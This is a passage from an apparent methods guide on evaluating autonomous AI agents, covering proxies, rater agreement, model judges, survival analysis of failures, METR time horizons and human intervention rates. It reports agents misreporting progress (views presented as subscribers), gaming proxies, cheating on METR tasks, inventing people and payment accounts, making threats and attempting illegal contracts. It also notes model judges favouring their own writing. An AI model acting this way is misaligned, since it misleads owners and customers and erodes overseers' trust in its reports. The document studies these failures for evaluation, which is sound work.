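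Survival after the agent stops is the hardest of the five measures to fake, because the agent can no longer inflate the numbers. It also takes the longest to measure, and the evaluator has to decide what stopping involves. If the agent was the only moderator, removing it may let spam destroy an otherwise healthy forum, so handing moderation to a member beforehand makes the test fairer. Measurement should begin some weeks after the agent leaves, because farewells produce activity, as the Village's newsletter readers showed. A low survival rate does not always mean failure, since a group formed to plan one event has good reason to dissolve afterwards.

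### Testing a proxy against an independent judgement

Evaluators often want a proxy that is quicker and easier to use than surveys or long waits. They can test a proxy by calculating it for a set of communities and comparing the results with independent judgements of those communities. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) draws on a survey that could provide such judgements. Members of 2,151 Reddit communities rated nine aspects of their community's health, such as safety, trustworthiness and content quality, on an 11-point scale.

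Here are two possible proxies for five newsletters, with invented figures. The readers' rating is the independent judgement.

| Newsletter | Subscribers | Commenters who return within a month | Readers' rating, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 9% | 5.1 |
| B | 900 | 31% | 7.8 |
| C | 400 | 24% | 6.9 |
| D | 150 | 28% | 8.2 |
| E | 60 | 15% | 6.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two columns order the newsletters:

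ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a newsletter's ranks in the two columns, and n is the number of newsletters. The value of ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. For subscribers against ratings, Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3. For returning commenters against ratings, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the number of returning commenters seems to be a much better proxy than the number of subscribers.

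Five newsletters are too few to be sure that the proxy tracks readers' ratings. Of the 120 possible orders, five would match the ratings at least this well, so a proxy unrelated to the ratings has about a 4% chance of matching them this well. An evaluator who tries twenty such proxies should expect roughly one to do so. Choosing a proxy on one set of communities and testing it on another guards against this.

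Even a proxy that passes the test can become misleading once an agent optimizes for it, which is Goodhart's law. In ordinary newsletters, people may comment again because they enjoy the discussion. An agent could increase repeat comments by ending every reply with a question, so that readers feel obliged to answer. The proxy therefore has to pass the test again on communities that agents have been trying to grow.

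Claude Opus 4.5's later work on its newsletter shows that an agent can pursue a proxy while making little progress on its goal. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the agent's goal was to gain subscribers in 2026, but it forgot this until an organiser reminded it in June. It liked more than 5,000 of other people's posts as part of a campaign, while its subscriber count hovered between 1,880 and 2,000 and ended at around 2,100. In November the agent acknowledged that it had been reporting views when its goal was subscribers. Meanwhile, a reader named Kira had found seven errors in one of its articles, and the agent published a dated correction. Such careful reading is a good sign for a newsletter, but Kira adds no more to the subscriber count than someone who never opens an issue.

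Agents can still aim for quantity when asked for quality. AI Digest reports that when the organisers told the agents to run YouTube channels and make between one and ten good videos each, several took this to mean ten.

### Rubrics and blind panels

When no proxy is good enough, the evaluator can ask people to judge the work directly. A rubric tells them what to look for and describes each level of quality. For the astronomy forum, one line might be "members help one another":

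- 0: members' questions usually go unanswered.
- 1: most questions get a useful answer, but usually from the agent.
- 2: most questions get a useful answer from another member.

As with Goal Attainment Scaling, someone has to write these levels before the run. But they describe what happens on the forum rather than what anyone expected, so they can stay the same for more capable models.

The judges should read threads chosen at random from the forum's full record, because the agent would pick its successes. They also should not know which model ran the forum, or whether an agent ran it at all. The evaluator can mix in threads from similar forums run by people and remove the names. Such blinding often fails because agents have recognisable writing styles. The evaluator can check how well the blinding worked by asking the judges afterwards to guess which threads came from agent-run forums.

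The panel's verdicts mean little if its raters interpret the rubric differently. For example, two raters might read the same 50 threads and disagree about which ones show community members helping one another.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 threads, or 80%. But each passes 60% of the threads, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. Both would pass a thread 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would fail it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), for a chance agreement of 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

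κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 50 threads, the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.81, so the raters' true level of agreement could be anywhere from fairly poor to very good.

Kappa also depends on how common passes are. If both raters pass 45 threads and again agree on 40, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. All 40 agreements are then passes, so the 80% agreement gives no evidence that the raters can recognise a bad thread. Publishing the full table keeps readers from being misled by either number alone.

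If kappa is low, the raters can discuss some practice threads, rewrite the unclear parts of the rubric and then rate new threads. A high kappa shows only that the raters apply the rubric in the same way, not that their ratings are correct. Both raters could, for example, mistake the agent's second account for a human member.

### Comparing two at a time

Judges who struggle to give a newsletter a score out of ten can often say which of two they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a ranking. It gives each newsletter a positive number, its strength s, and assumes that:

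probability that A beats B = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

Suppose judges prefer A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons and B to C in 24 of 36. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. If C has a strength of 1, B has a strength of 2 and A has a strength of 6. The model predicts that judges would prefer A to C in 6 of 7 comparisons, or about 86%, although no judge has compared them.

The evaluator can test that prediction. If judges choose A over C only half the time, no set of strengths will fit all three results well. The judges may be using different standards for different pairs, perhaps judging A and B on their writing but A and C on the discussion among readers. Comparing each quality separately would be more informative than an overall ranking.

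With results from every pair, a computer finds the strengths that make the judges' choices most likely. It maximises:

L = Π [s_i ÷ (s_i + s_j)]^(w_ij)

Here w_ij is the number of times newsletter i beat newsletter j, and Π means multiplying over all pairs. If one newsletter wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit, so the evaluator usually needs more comparisons or stronger competitors.

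The strengths in the model are only relative, so multiplying them all by ten changes none of the probabilities. A ranking of three newsletters therefore doesn't show whether all three are excellent or nobody reads any of them. Including a few newsletters written by people, with known records, gives the ranking a reference point. A thousand judgements about two newsletters can establish which one people prefer, but they cover only one run of each agent, and a second run might reverse the preference.

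### Language models as judges

A model can read an entire forum for much less than a panel would cost. Some benchmarks, including OSWorld 2.0, already use models to grade the parts that a program can't check. A model's ratings need the same test of agreement as a human rater's, and they may pass on one question and fail on another. In the 2024 study of Reddit moderators, GPT-4 sorted communities by topic from their names and matched people's labels in 86.1% of the test cases. The study used members' own ratings to measure the health of the communities, which is much harder to infer from a name.

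Claude models write AI Digest's summaries of the Village goals, so the summaries give informal evidence of how a model judges open-ended work. AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized the kindness goal and the newsletter goal, and was much more critical of the first. It did not treat the agents' 157 acts of kindness as successes, and noted that they had only one confirmed positive response. In the newsletter summary, it described paywalls and disabled comment sections that had blocked the agents, then immediately repeated that they had commented on 50 sites with a 100% success rate. That rate could be right only if it left out the failed attempts.

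Unlike the newsletter goal, the kindness goal came with a written rule for what counted. Two summaries are too few to show that the rule made the difference, but giving a model judge both a rule and the original records is a sensible precaution, since the judge may otherwise just repeat the agents' claims.

Model judges also have biases that a rubric may not remove. Researchers have found that these judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. Position bias is the simplest to check, because the evaluator can show each pair in both orders and see whether the verdict changes. If a judge compares 100 pairs and changes its choice in 30 of them, those 30 should count as ties, because the order decided the winner.

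Length matters a great deal for agents because they write so much. While 15 people attended the June 2026 event, Village agents in another chat room were filling an online gallery that reached 253 web pages. A judge that rewards volume might consider this a triumph, though it did nothing to bring anyone through the door. The Bradley-Terry model can include terms for both length and position:

ln(odds that A beats B) = ln(s_A) − ln(s_B) + c·p + d·(length of A − length of B)

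Here p is 1 if A is shown to the judge first and −1 if B is. The computer estimates c, d and the strengths together from the judge's choices. A large c means that order affects the verdict. A large d is harder to interpret, because longer work may really be better. Having people judge some of the same pairs shows whether the model favors longer work more than they do.

Human judgements are also needed to detect whether a model judge favours its own writing. If the judge prefers newsletters written by the same model in 62% of pairs, those newsletters may be better. But if blind human judges prefer them in only 50% of the same pairs, the gap of 12 percentage points suggests bias. Using a judge from another company helps, though models trained on similar text may favour similar writing. The Village summaries have no such safeguard, since a Claude model assesses a group in which Claude agents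 do much of the work.

The evaluator should compare the model's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. If two human raters have a kappa of 0.58 and the model has 0.55 with each of them, the model is about as consistent as a third person would be. The evaluator should still read the disagreements, because ten errors in 50 threads can decide which of two agents scores higher if they all favour the more talkative one, whereas scattered errors may largely cancel out.

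### Whether to score or only describe

The people who run the Village mostly prefer description. Tekofsky calls the project a field experiment, closer to anthropology in a real village than to a laboratory test. In Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve*, Binksmith similarly compares the Village to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study.

The best argument for this approach is that a description can include things nobody thought to put in a rubric. At the June 2026 event, an attendee held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked the agents what it was. One called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and the third a blank white rectangle. A rubric for hosting events would probably have covered turnout, organisation and enjoyment, but not whether the agents could see, even though their poor view of the room helps explain why they had so much trouble running the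 evening. A score would also suggest more precision than one evening with 15 people can support.

Those who favour structured judgement can reply that a description also contains judgements, but without a stated rule that others can inspect. The writer decides what to include and tends to give more space to amusing stories. AI Digest's summary treats the coat hanger as the highlight of the night and gives one sentence to the fact that most people who RSVP'd didn't come. A reader could easily finish it with a better opinion of the event than the turnout justifies. A rule fixed in advance makes a poor result harder to overlook, as the kindness goal showed. Someone choosing between two agents also has to compare them somehow, and without agreed criteria may pick the one whose story was told better.

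The case for describing an outcome rather than scoring it is stronger when there is only one run and nobody needs to choose between agents. A score would then have nothing to be compared with, and readers can learn more from a full account that includes counts and their sources. Scoring becomes worthwhile when several agents pursue the same goal under the same conditions, but the raters still need a detailed record and must agree reasonably well. If careful raters have revised the rubric and can't agree on which threads show members helping one another, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. It is better to publish some of the threads and explain where the raters differed.

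## Time to the first serious failure

An agent can sell stock, raise money or attract members for weeks and then make one mistake that does its owner more harm than all of that work did good. Anyone who plans to leave an agent unattended therefore wants to know how long it usually runs before its first serious failure, meaning one that meets a severity threshold fixed in advance. If a run ends without such a failure, its length is only a lower limit on the time to failure.

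### Choosing the threshold

Every long run contains many errors that don't matter, and a severity scale separates them from serious ones. Here is a possible scale, with invented limits, for an agent that runs a shop.

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, slight | Nobody outside the run notices | The agent clicks the wrong button and tries again |
| 2, moderate | Costs an outsider some time, or the shop less than $100 | The agent orders the same crate of drinks twice |
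| 3, serious | Costs the shop $100 or more, or gives outsiders false information that could cost them money | The agent tells customers to pay into an account that does not exist |
| 4, critical | Does harm that money and an apology cannot put right | The agent publishes customers' home addresses |

If the threshold is level 3, the clock stops at the first event of level 3 or 4.

The example for level 3 comes from the first phase of Project Vend. Anthropic reports that the shop agent, Claudius, for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The message was just as wrong even if every customer noticed and paid another way, so that nobody lost money. Rating an event by its likely harm keeps luck out of the result, but it leaves more to the raters' judgement.

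Some failures don't come from a single bad event. Forty needless giveaways of $5 cost as much as one $200 mistake, so the scale needs a rule for adding up losses with the same cause. It also needs a rule for inactivity, such as three days without work on the goal. In the worst run by o3-mini in the original Vending-Bench, the agent began typing out its commands as ordinary text instead of using its tools. It did nothing more for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

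Two blind raters from outside the experiment should classify the incidents separately, and a third can settle their disagreements. All three need to read every run's records equally closely, because a run that is read more closely will seem to fail sooner.

### Dating the failure

Suppose an agent copies a wrong account number into its memory on day 3, sends it to a customer on day 8, and receives a complaint on day 12. An evaluator could date the failure from its cause (day 3), its occurrence (day 8) or its discovery (day 12). The date of occurrence is usually the best choice, because the cause of some failures can't be identified and the date of discovery depends on how often people check. The delay between occurrence and discovery is worth reporting separately, because damage can continue until somebody notices the failure.

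An episode involving Claudius shows how much the time to the first serious failure depends on the definition of "serious failure". On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver customers' orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

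| What counts as the first serious failure | Date |
|---|---|
| A false claim to a business partner | 31 March |
| A promise to customers that the agent cannot keep | 1 April |
| A payment instruction with an invented account | Not in Anthropic's account |
| The cause of the identity confusion | Unknown |

The first two dates are a day apart, but the invented account could have come weeks earlier. Anthropic never found out what triggered the confusion, so measuring the time until the cause would give no result.

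The date of the first serious failure can depend heavily on which failures an evaluator counts. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier daily demands, and the notice it gave of legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it had paid 77 days of fees for a machine it was not restocking. An evaluator who counts only extreme threats would date the failure weeks later than one who counts the loss of a working business.

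### Calculating with runs that never failed

Suppose six copies of an agent each run an identical shop for up to 30 days. Four have a serious failure, on days 4, 9, 9 and 21. The other two reach day 30 without one. These two runs are censored, meaning they ended before the event of interest occurred.

Averaging the four failure times gives 10.75 days, which is far too low because it leaves out the two best runs. The average would still be 10.75 days if a hundred more copies had reached day 30 safely. Counting the two survivors as failures on day 30 raises the average to 17.2 days, which is still too low because both would have lasted longer.

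If the risk of failure is the same every day, the solution is to count all the running time:

- Running time: 4 + 9 + 9 + 21 + 30 + 30 = 103 run-days
- Failure rate: 4 ÷ 103 ≈ 0.039 per day
- Mean time to failure: 103 ÷ 4 ≈ 26 days

The formula gives the failure rate λ that makes the data most likely. With a constant rate λ, the chance of lasting t days is e^(−λt). Each failure adds a factor of λ, so the likelihood of the six runs is λ⁴·e^(−103λ), which is highest when λ is 4/103.

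Four failures are too few to estimate the mean time to failure precisely. The 95% interval for the expected number of failures runs from 1.09 to 10.24. Dividing 103 days by each limit gives a mean time to failure of roughly 10 to 95 days.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate doesn't require a constant rate. On each day with a failure, the evaluator works out what share of the runs still going got through that day, then multiplies the shares together:

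S(t) = Π(1 − failures ÷ runs still going)

| Day | Runs still going | Failures | Share that got through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.33 |

The median is day 9, the first day on which survival is 0.50 or less. Survival stays at exactly 0.50 until day 21, so some programs report the midpoint, day 15. The median is as uncertain as the mean, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.90 for survival past day 9.

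In this example, the survival column is the share of the six runs that had not failed. The method becomes more useful when a run ends early for a reason unrelated to failure. If one of the two survivors had lost its server on day 6, it would be counted among the runs still going on day 4 but not on day 9. Survival would fall to 0.42 on day 9 and 0.21 on day 21.

The median of 9 days is lower than the mean of 26 partly because a few long runs pull the mean up. At a constant failure rate, a mean of 26 days corresponds to a median of about 18. The remaining difference comes from the early failures. Three of the six runs failed by day 9, compared with about 1.8 expected at a constant rate. That would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the data do not rule out a constant rate. The mean also depends on the same rate continuing after day 30, where the Kaplan-Meier estimate ends.

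Both methods treat the six runs as independent. If a change to a supplier's website caused both failures on day 9, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### When no run fails

If all six copies reached day 30, the estimated failure rate would be zero, but the agent would not be perfectly safe. The chance of no failures in T run-days is e^(−λT). This drops to 5% when λT is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

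upper 95% limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ run-days without a failure

For 180 run-days, the limit is one failure every 60 days. An agent failing at that rate would have a 39% chance of a serious failure in any month. A single clean 30-day run shows only that the mean time to failure is probably more than 10 days.

To establish a rate below one failure a year, an evaluator needs about three years of running time without a failure. Running 36 copies for a month each would provide equivalent evidence only if the risk in later months is the same as in the first.

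### Stopping a run because it looks dangerous

The calculations above assume that a censored run faced the same future risk as the runs that continued. This is reasonable when a run ends because its planned 30 days are up or a server fails. It is wrong when an operator stops a run because the agent seems about to do damage or has drawn complaints about spam, since those runs were the most likely to fail next.

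If a careful operator had stopped each of the four bad runs one day before its failure, the data would show no failures in 99 run-days. By the rule of three, the mean time to failure would be above 33 days. The same agent would look safer because the operator was watching it closely.

One remedy is to count emergency stops as events and report the time to "serious failure or emergency stop". Another is to calculate the mean time to failure under two extreme assumptions, which shows how much the result depends on the operator's judgement. If each stopped run was about to fail, there were four failures in 99 run-days, a mean of about 25 days. If each would have reached day 30 without failing, there would have been no failures in 180 run-days, and the mean is probably above 60 days.

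A fixed limit can also cause problems if the agent's behaviour affects when the run ends. Vending-Bench limited messages rather than days, so an agent that mostly waited for the next day ran for more simulated days.

### Breakdowns in simulated shops

The risk of failure could grow during a run as errors build up in the agent's memory, or fall as the agent learns the job. Backlund and Petersson provided some early evidence in February 2025 by recording how long each Vending-Bench agent kept selling products.

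| Manager | Mean days until sales stopped | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73% |
| One person | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 13% |

The person was still selling when the session ended, so 67 days is a censored time, and we cannot conclude from GPT-4o mini's 71 days that it would have outlasted the person. If Sonnet was also still selling at the end of some of its five runs, its average of 102 days is too low.

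The limit on how much recent history the agents could see does not seem to explain why they stopped selling. On average, Sonnet stopped 51 days after reaching this limit, while Haiku stopped 24 days before reaching it. Across nine models, the correlation between when agents reached the limit and when they stopped selling was only 0.17. Agents with a larger memory also did worse in a separate test.

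The failures usually began when an agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected date. It failed to restock the machine, then tried to solve a problem that the delivery would have resolved by the afternoon. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the agent declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. The agents could make the same mistake with every new order, which suggests that the risk recurs rather than steadily grows.

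Averages don't show how failures are spread over time. Four of the five Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed within a few days, so the fifth must have kept selling for roughly two months to bring the average to 15 days. Agents that survived the early days used their tools much less after about day 120. The risk of failure may have been high both early and late in a run, but five runs per model are too few to tell.

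These models are long out of date. The leading agents in Vending-Bench 2 almost certainly kept making sales for longer than agents did in 2025, given their closing balances, but those balances don't show when any breakdown occurred.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a 50% time horizon for each model, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. People often mistake this figure for how long an agent can run unattended. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

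METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that an agent's time horizon is not the length of time it can act autonomously. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon if its work consists of short tasks. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, yet it ran Anthropic's shop for about a month.

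The time to the first serious failure in a shop depends on how many tasks the agent does each day and how often one goes badly wrong. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a day and each has a 0.2% chance of causing a serious failure. The daily risk is about 4%, and the mean time to failure is 25 days. With a 2% chance per task, the mean falls to two and a half days, but a figure for 50% success can't distinguish these two agents.

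Time horizons are harder to measure at higher success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than for 50%, and had too little data to measure the 95% horizon with confidence. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

The tasks are now also too easy for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

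Cheating made the June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even more uncertain. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it accepted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new set of METR evaluations in November. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by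 OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than METR's figures suggest. He is a commentator rather than an evaluator, but his argument is consistent with the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

### Constant risk, falling risk or harder tasks

METR's curve still seems to offer evidence about how risk changes, because success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need:

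chance of success = (1/2)^(task length ÷ horizon)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This pattern would arise if long tasks were chains of steps and failing any one step meant failing the whole task. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

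People did not fit the pattern as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk of failure would predict a 6% success rate at 12 hours. Their actual rate was above 20%.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, offers an explanation without any risk over time. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating in the Bradley-Terry model, with the agent and the task as the two competitors. In the simplest version:

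chance of success = horizon ÷ (horizon + task length)

Hamilton (2026) returned to survival analysis but used a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change over time. Its shape parameter k is 1 when the risk is constant, below 1 when it falls, and above 1 when it grows. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven.

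The table compares the three curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Curve | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Difficulty rating | 80% | 20% | 36 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |

The curves are fairly close at 15 minutes but far apart at 99% reliability, the level that matters most for an agent working alone. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate. He also called horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

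But the curve can fall even if the risk stays constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 1% a minute and the other half 10%. Overall success drops by 36% in the first ten minutes and by only 25% in the next ten. The risk seems to fall because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's results make it likely. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

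The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks got hardly any harder for models as human completion time rose from 2 to 30 minutes.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a risk of failure that grows during a task, and suggests using repeated runs instead. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk grows, failure is more likely in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new one, so succeeding twice at the one-hour task is more likely than succeeding once at the two-hour task.

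This test showed no clear sign of falling risk for any model in METR's data. In the older data, it pointed to growing risk for five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared technical faults. In the newer data, it pointed to growing risk for nine of ten leading models across all tasks, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder from the start, that could explain the apparent growth in risk.

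Experiments that vary the length of the same task avoid this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 such attempts. A constant risk of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model, so neither pattern can safely be assumed for an agent running a shop or a charity drive.

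An evaluator can at least compare early and late failures in the existing runs. The six invented runs had three failures in the 52 run-days up to day 10 and one in the 51 run-days after it. If the failure rate were constant, a split at least this skewed toward early failures would occur about a third of the time. Even a clear difference over many more runs could mean only that the unluckiest shops had failed first. In a simulation, the evaluator could also save a shop's state on day 20 and continue from it twice, once with the original agent and once with a copy whose memory is empty. If the original tends to fail sooner across many such pairs, its accumulated memory is probably making it less reliable.

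## Human interventions per unit of time

Counting interventions, the human acts that change what the agent does or repair what it did, shows how much of the result depended on people. An agent running a shop can go a month without a serious failure because it works well or because someone corrected it every afternoon. The time to the first serious failure is the same in both cases, but an owner who plans to leave the agent alone needs to know whether it relied on those corrections.

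### What counts as an intervention

People do many things for an agent, and only some of them are evidence about how well it works alone.

| Human act | Example | Does it belong in the autonomy measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical help the agent can't do without | Staff fill the shelves | No. It is part of the set-up, though its cost may count against profit |
| Required approval | A person confirms each purchase | Only if the person refuses or changes the purchase |
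| Answer to a question | The agent asks which supplier the owner prefers | On a separate line |
| Correction | An employee tells the agent that a contract is illegal | Yes |
| Rescue from technical trouble | Someone restarts a frozen browser | Yes if the agent caused the trouble, otherwise on a separate line |
| Change of goal or prompt | The operator tells the agent to stop emailing strangers | Yes if the operator is reacting to the agent's behaviour, no if the change was planned |
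| Safety stop | The operator freezes the agent's card after several strange payments | Yes, with a description of each one |

An intervention should count against an agent only if a more capable agent could have avoided it. Carrying a crate of drinks should not count, because no language model can do that. Approving a purchase should not count either if a person must approve every purchase, good or bad.

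Questions from the agent are harder to classify. It is sensible for an agent to ask about its owner's preferences, but it shouldn't need to ask for a password already in its memory. Counting both as faults encourages the agent to guess, as the iPhone app agent may have done with Apple's form. It is safer to report questions separately and have a reviewer mark the avoidable ones.

Unlike other interventions, a change to the prompt has a lasting effect, so one new sentence can prevent dozens of later corrections. In the second phase of Project Vend, the shop agent Claudius and its chief executive, another agent called Seymour Cash, sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually fixed this with firmer prompting, which also helped with unwise discounts. The evaluator should therefore record the date and wording of each prompt change and calculate the intervention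 rate before and after it.

The specification also has to define a single intervention. Twelve messages about one mistaken order count as one intervention, but correcting the same mistake again the next day counts as another. A correction should count no matter who makes it. If employees have to remind an agent to enforce its attendance policy, that is an intervention even though the agent manages them.

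### Choosing the exposure

Suppose an agent runs a shop for 30 days, four hours a day. It takes 6,000 actions, makes 300 sales and needs nine interventions that count toward the autonomy measure.

| Exposure | Calculation | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Active hours | 9 ÷ 120 | 7.5 per 100 hours |
| Clock hours | 9 ÷ 720 | 1.25 per 100 hours |
| Actions | 9 ÷ 6,000 | 1.5 per 1,000 actions |
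| Transactions | 9 ÷ 300 | 3 per 100 sales |

The rate per clock hour is six times lower only because the agent was switched off for 20 hours a day. A company that compared this rate with a competitor's rate per active hour would seem to have a much better agent. Clock time is still useful to an owner, who can expect a call about every three days.

Active hours are better for comparing agents with different schedules, but they can include a lot of waiting. The iPhone app needed five interventions in about ten days, or roughly 2 per 100 clock hours, but for nearly all of that time the agent was only checking whether Apple had made a decision. A rate per action can also mislead, because an agent that takes ten clicks to do a two-click job will appear to need less help. The rate per sale avoids both problems but rises in a month with few sales.

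Nine interventions are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the expected number is 4.1 to 17.1, or 3.4 to 14.2 per 100 active hours. Two equally reliable agents with 13 interventions between them over equal active time would split them 9 to 4 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time, so a second agent that needed only four in the same 120 hours would not clearly be more reliable, even though its rate would be less than half the first agent's. Real interventions often come in clusters, as when one broken website causes three in a morning, so the uncertainty is usually greater.

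Counting interventions gives a one-line reply the same weight as an afternoon of help. If eight of the nine interventions took five minutes each and the ninth took 200 minutes, people spent 240 minutes helping the agent, or two minutes per active hour. The robotaxi company Cruise reported help as a share of time. In Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*, Kyle Vogt puts remote assistance at 2–4% of the time on average, which is 1.2 to 2.4 minutes per hour.

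Time spent watching the agent should be recorded separately from time spent intervening. A supervisor who reads every message for a month may intervene for only four hours, but the business also pays for the time spent reading.

### What the field runs disclose

No published account of the main shop experiments gives enough detail to calculate an intervention rate, although they describe the help people gave. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could not make payments because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. The number of purchases people refused would be evidence about Claudius's judgement, but Anthropic does not report it.

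Anthropic concludes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". Some of this was physical work, such as delivering goods and stacking shelves, and some was getting the agents out of trouble with customers. For example, both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague had to explain that Claudius could not hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

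Colleagues in the conversation made both corrections, so a log of the official supervisors' actions could have missed them. Employees also caused much of the trouble by testing how easily they could fool the agents. One persuaded Claudius that a staff member called Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Seymour Cash to the job. These tests became less frequent as the novelty wore off, and an intervention rate would probably have fallen for that reason alone.

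Replacing a human supervisor with an agent can also lower the intervention rate without making the business more reliable. Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Each denial would have counted as a human intervention if a person had made it, but none counted because an agent made them.

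The AI Village cut back human help when it closed its chat to visitors midway through the merchandise contest. AI Village calls the achievements after that "almost fully autonomous" but gives no count of interventions for either period. Any comparison would have to split the contest at the date the chat closed.

Unlike setting the next goal, some of the team's later interventions should count against autonomy because the team was reacting to what the agents had done. For example, the team told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

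Andon Labs had to step in several times at Andon Market because its agent, Luna, did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees paid attention to it themselves, according to etailment, which cites Spiegel. Luna is supposed to work around the clock, so even ten such interventions in five months would be fewer than 0.3 per 100 hours, a rate that could falsely reassure an employer. Interventions per 100 shifts would be more informative, since most of Luna's hours involve no decision about staff.

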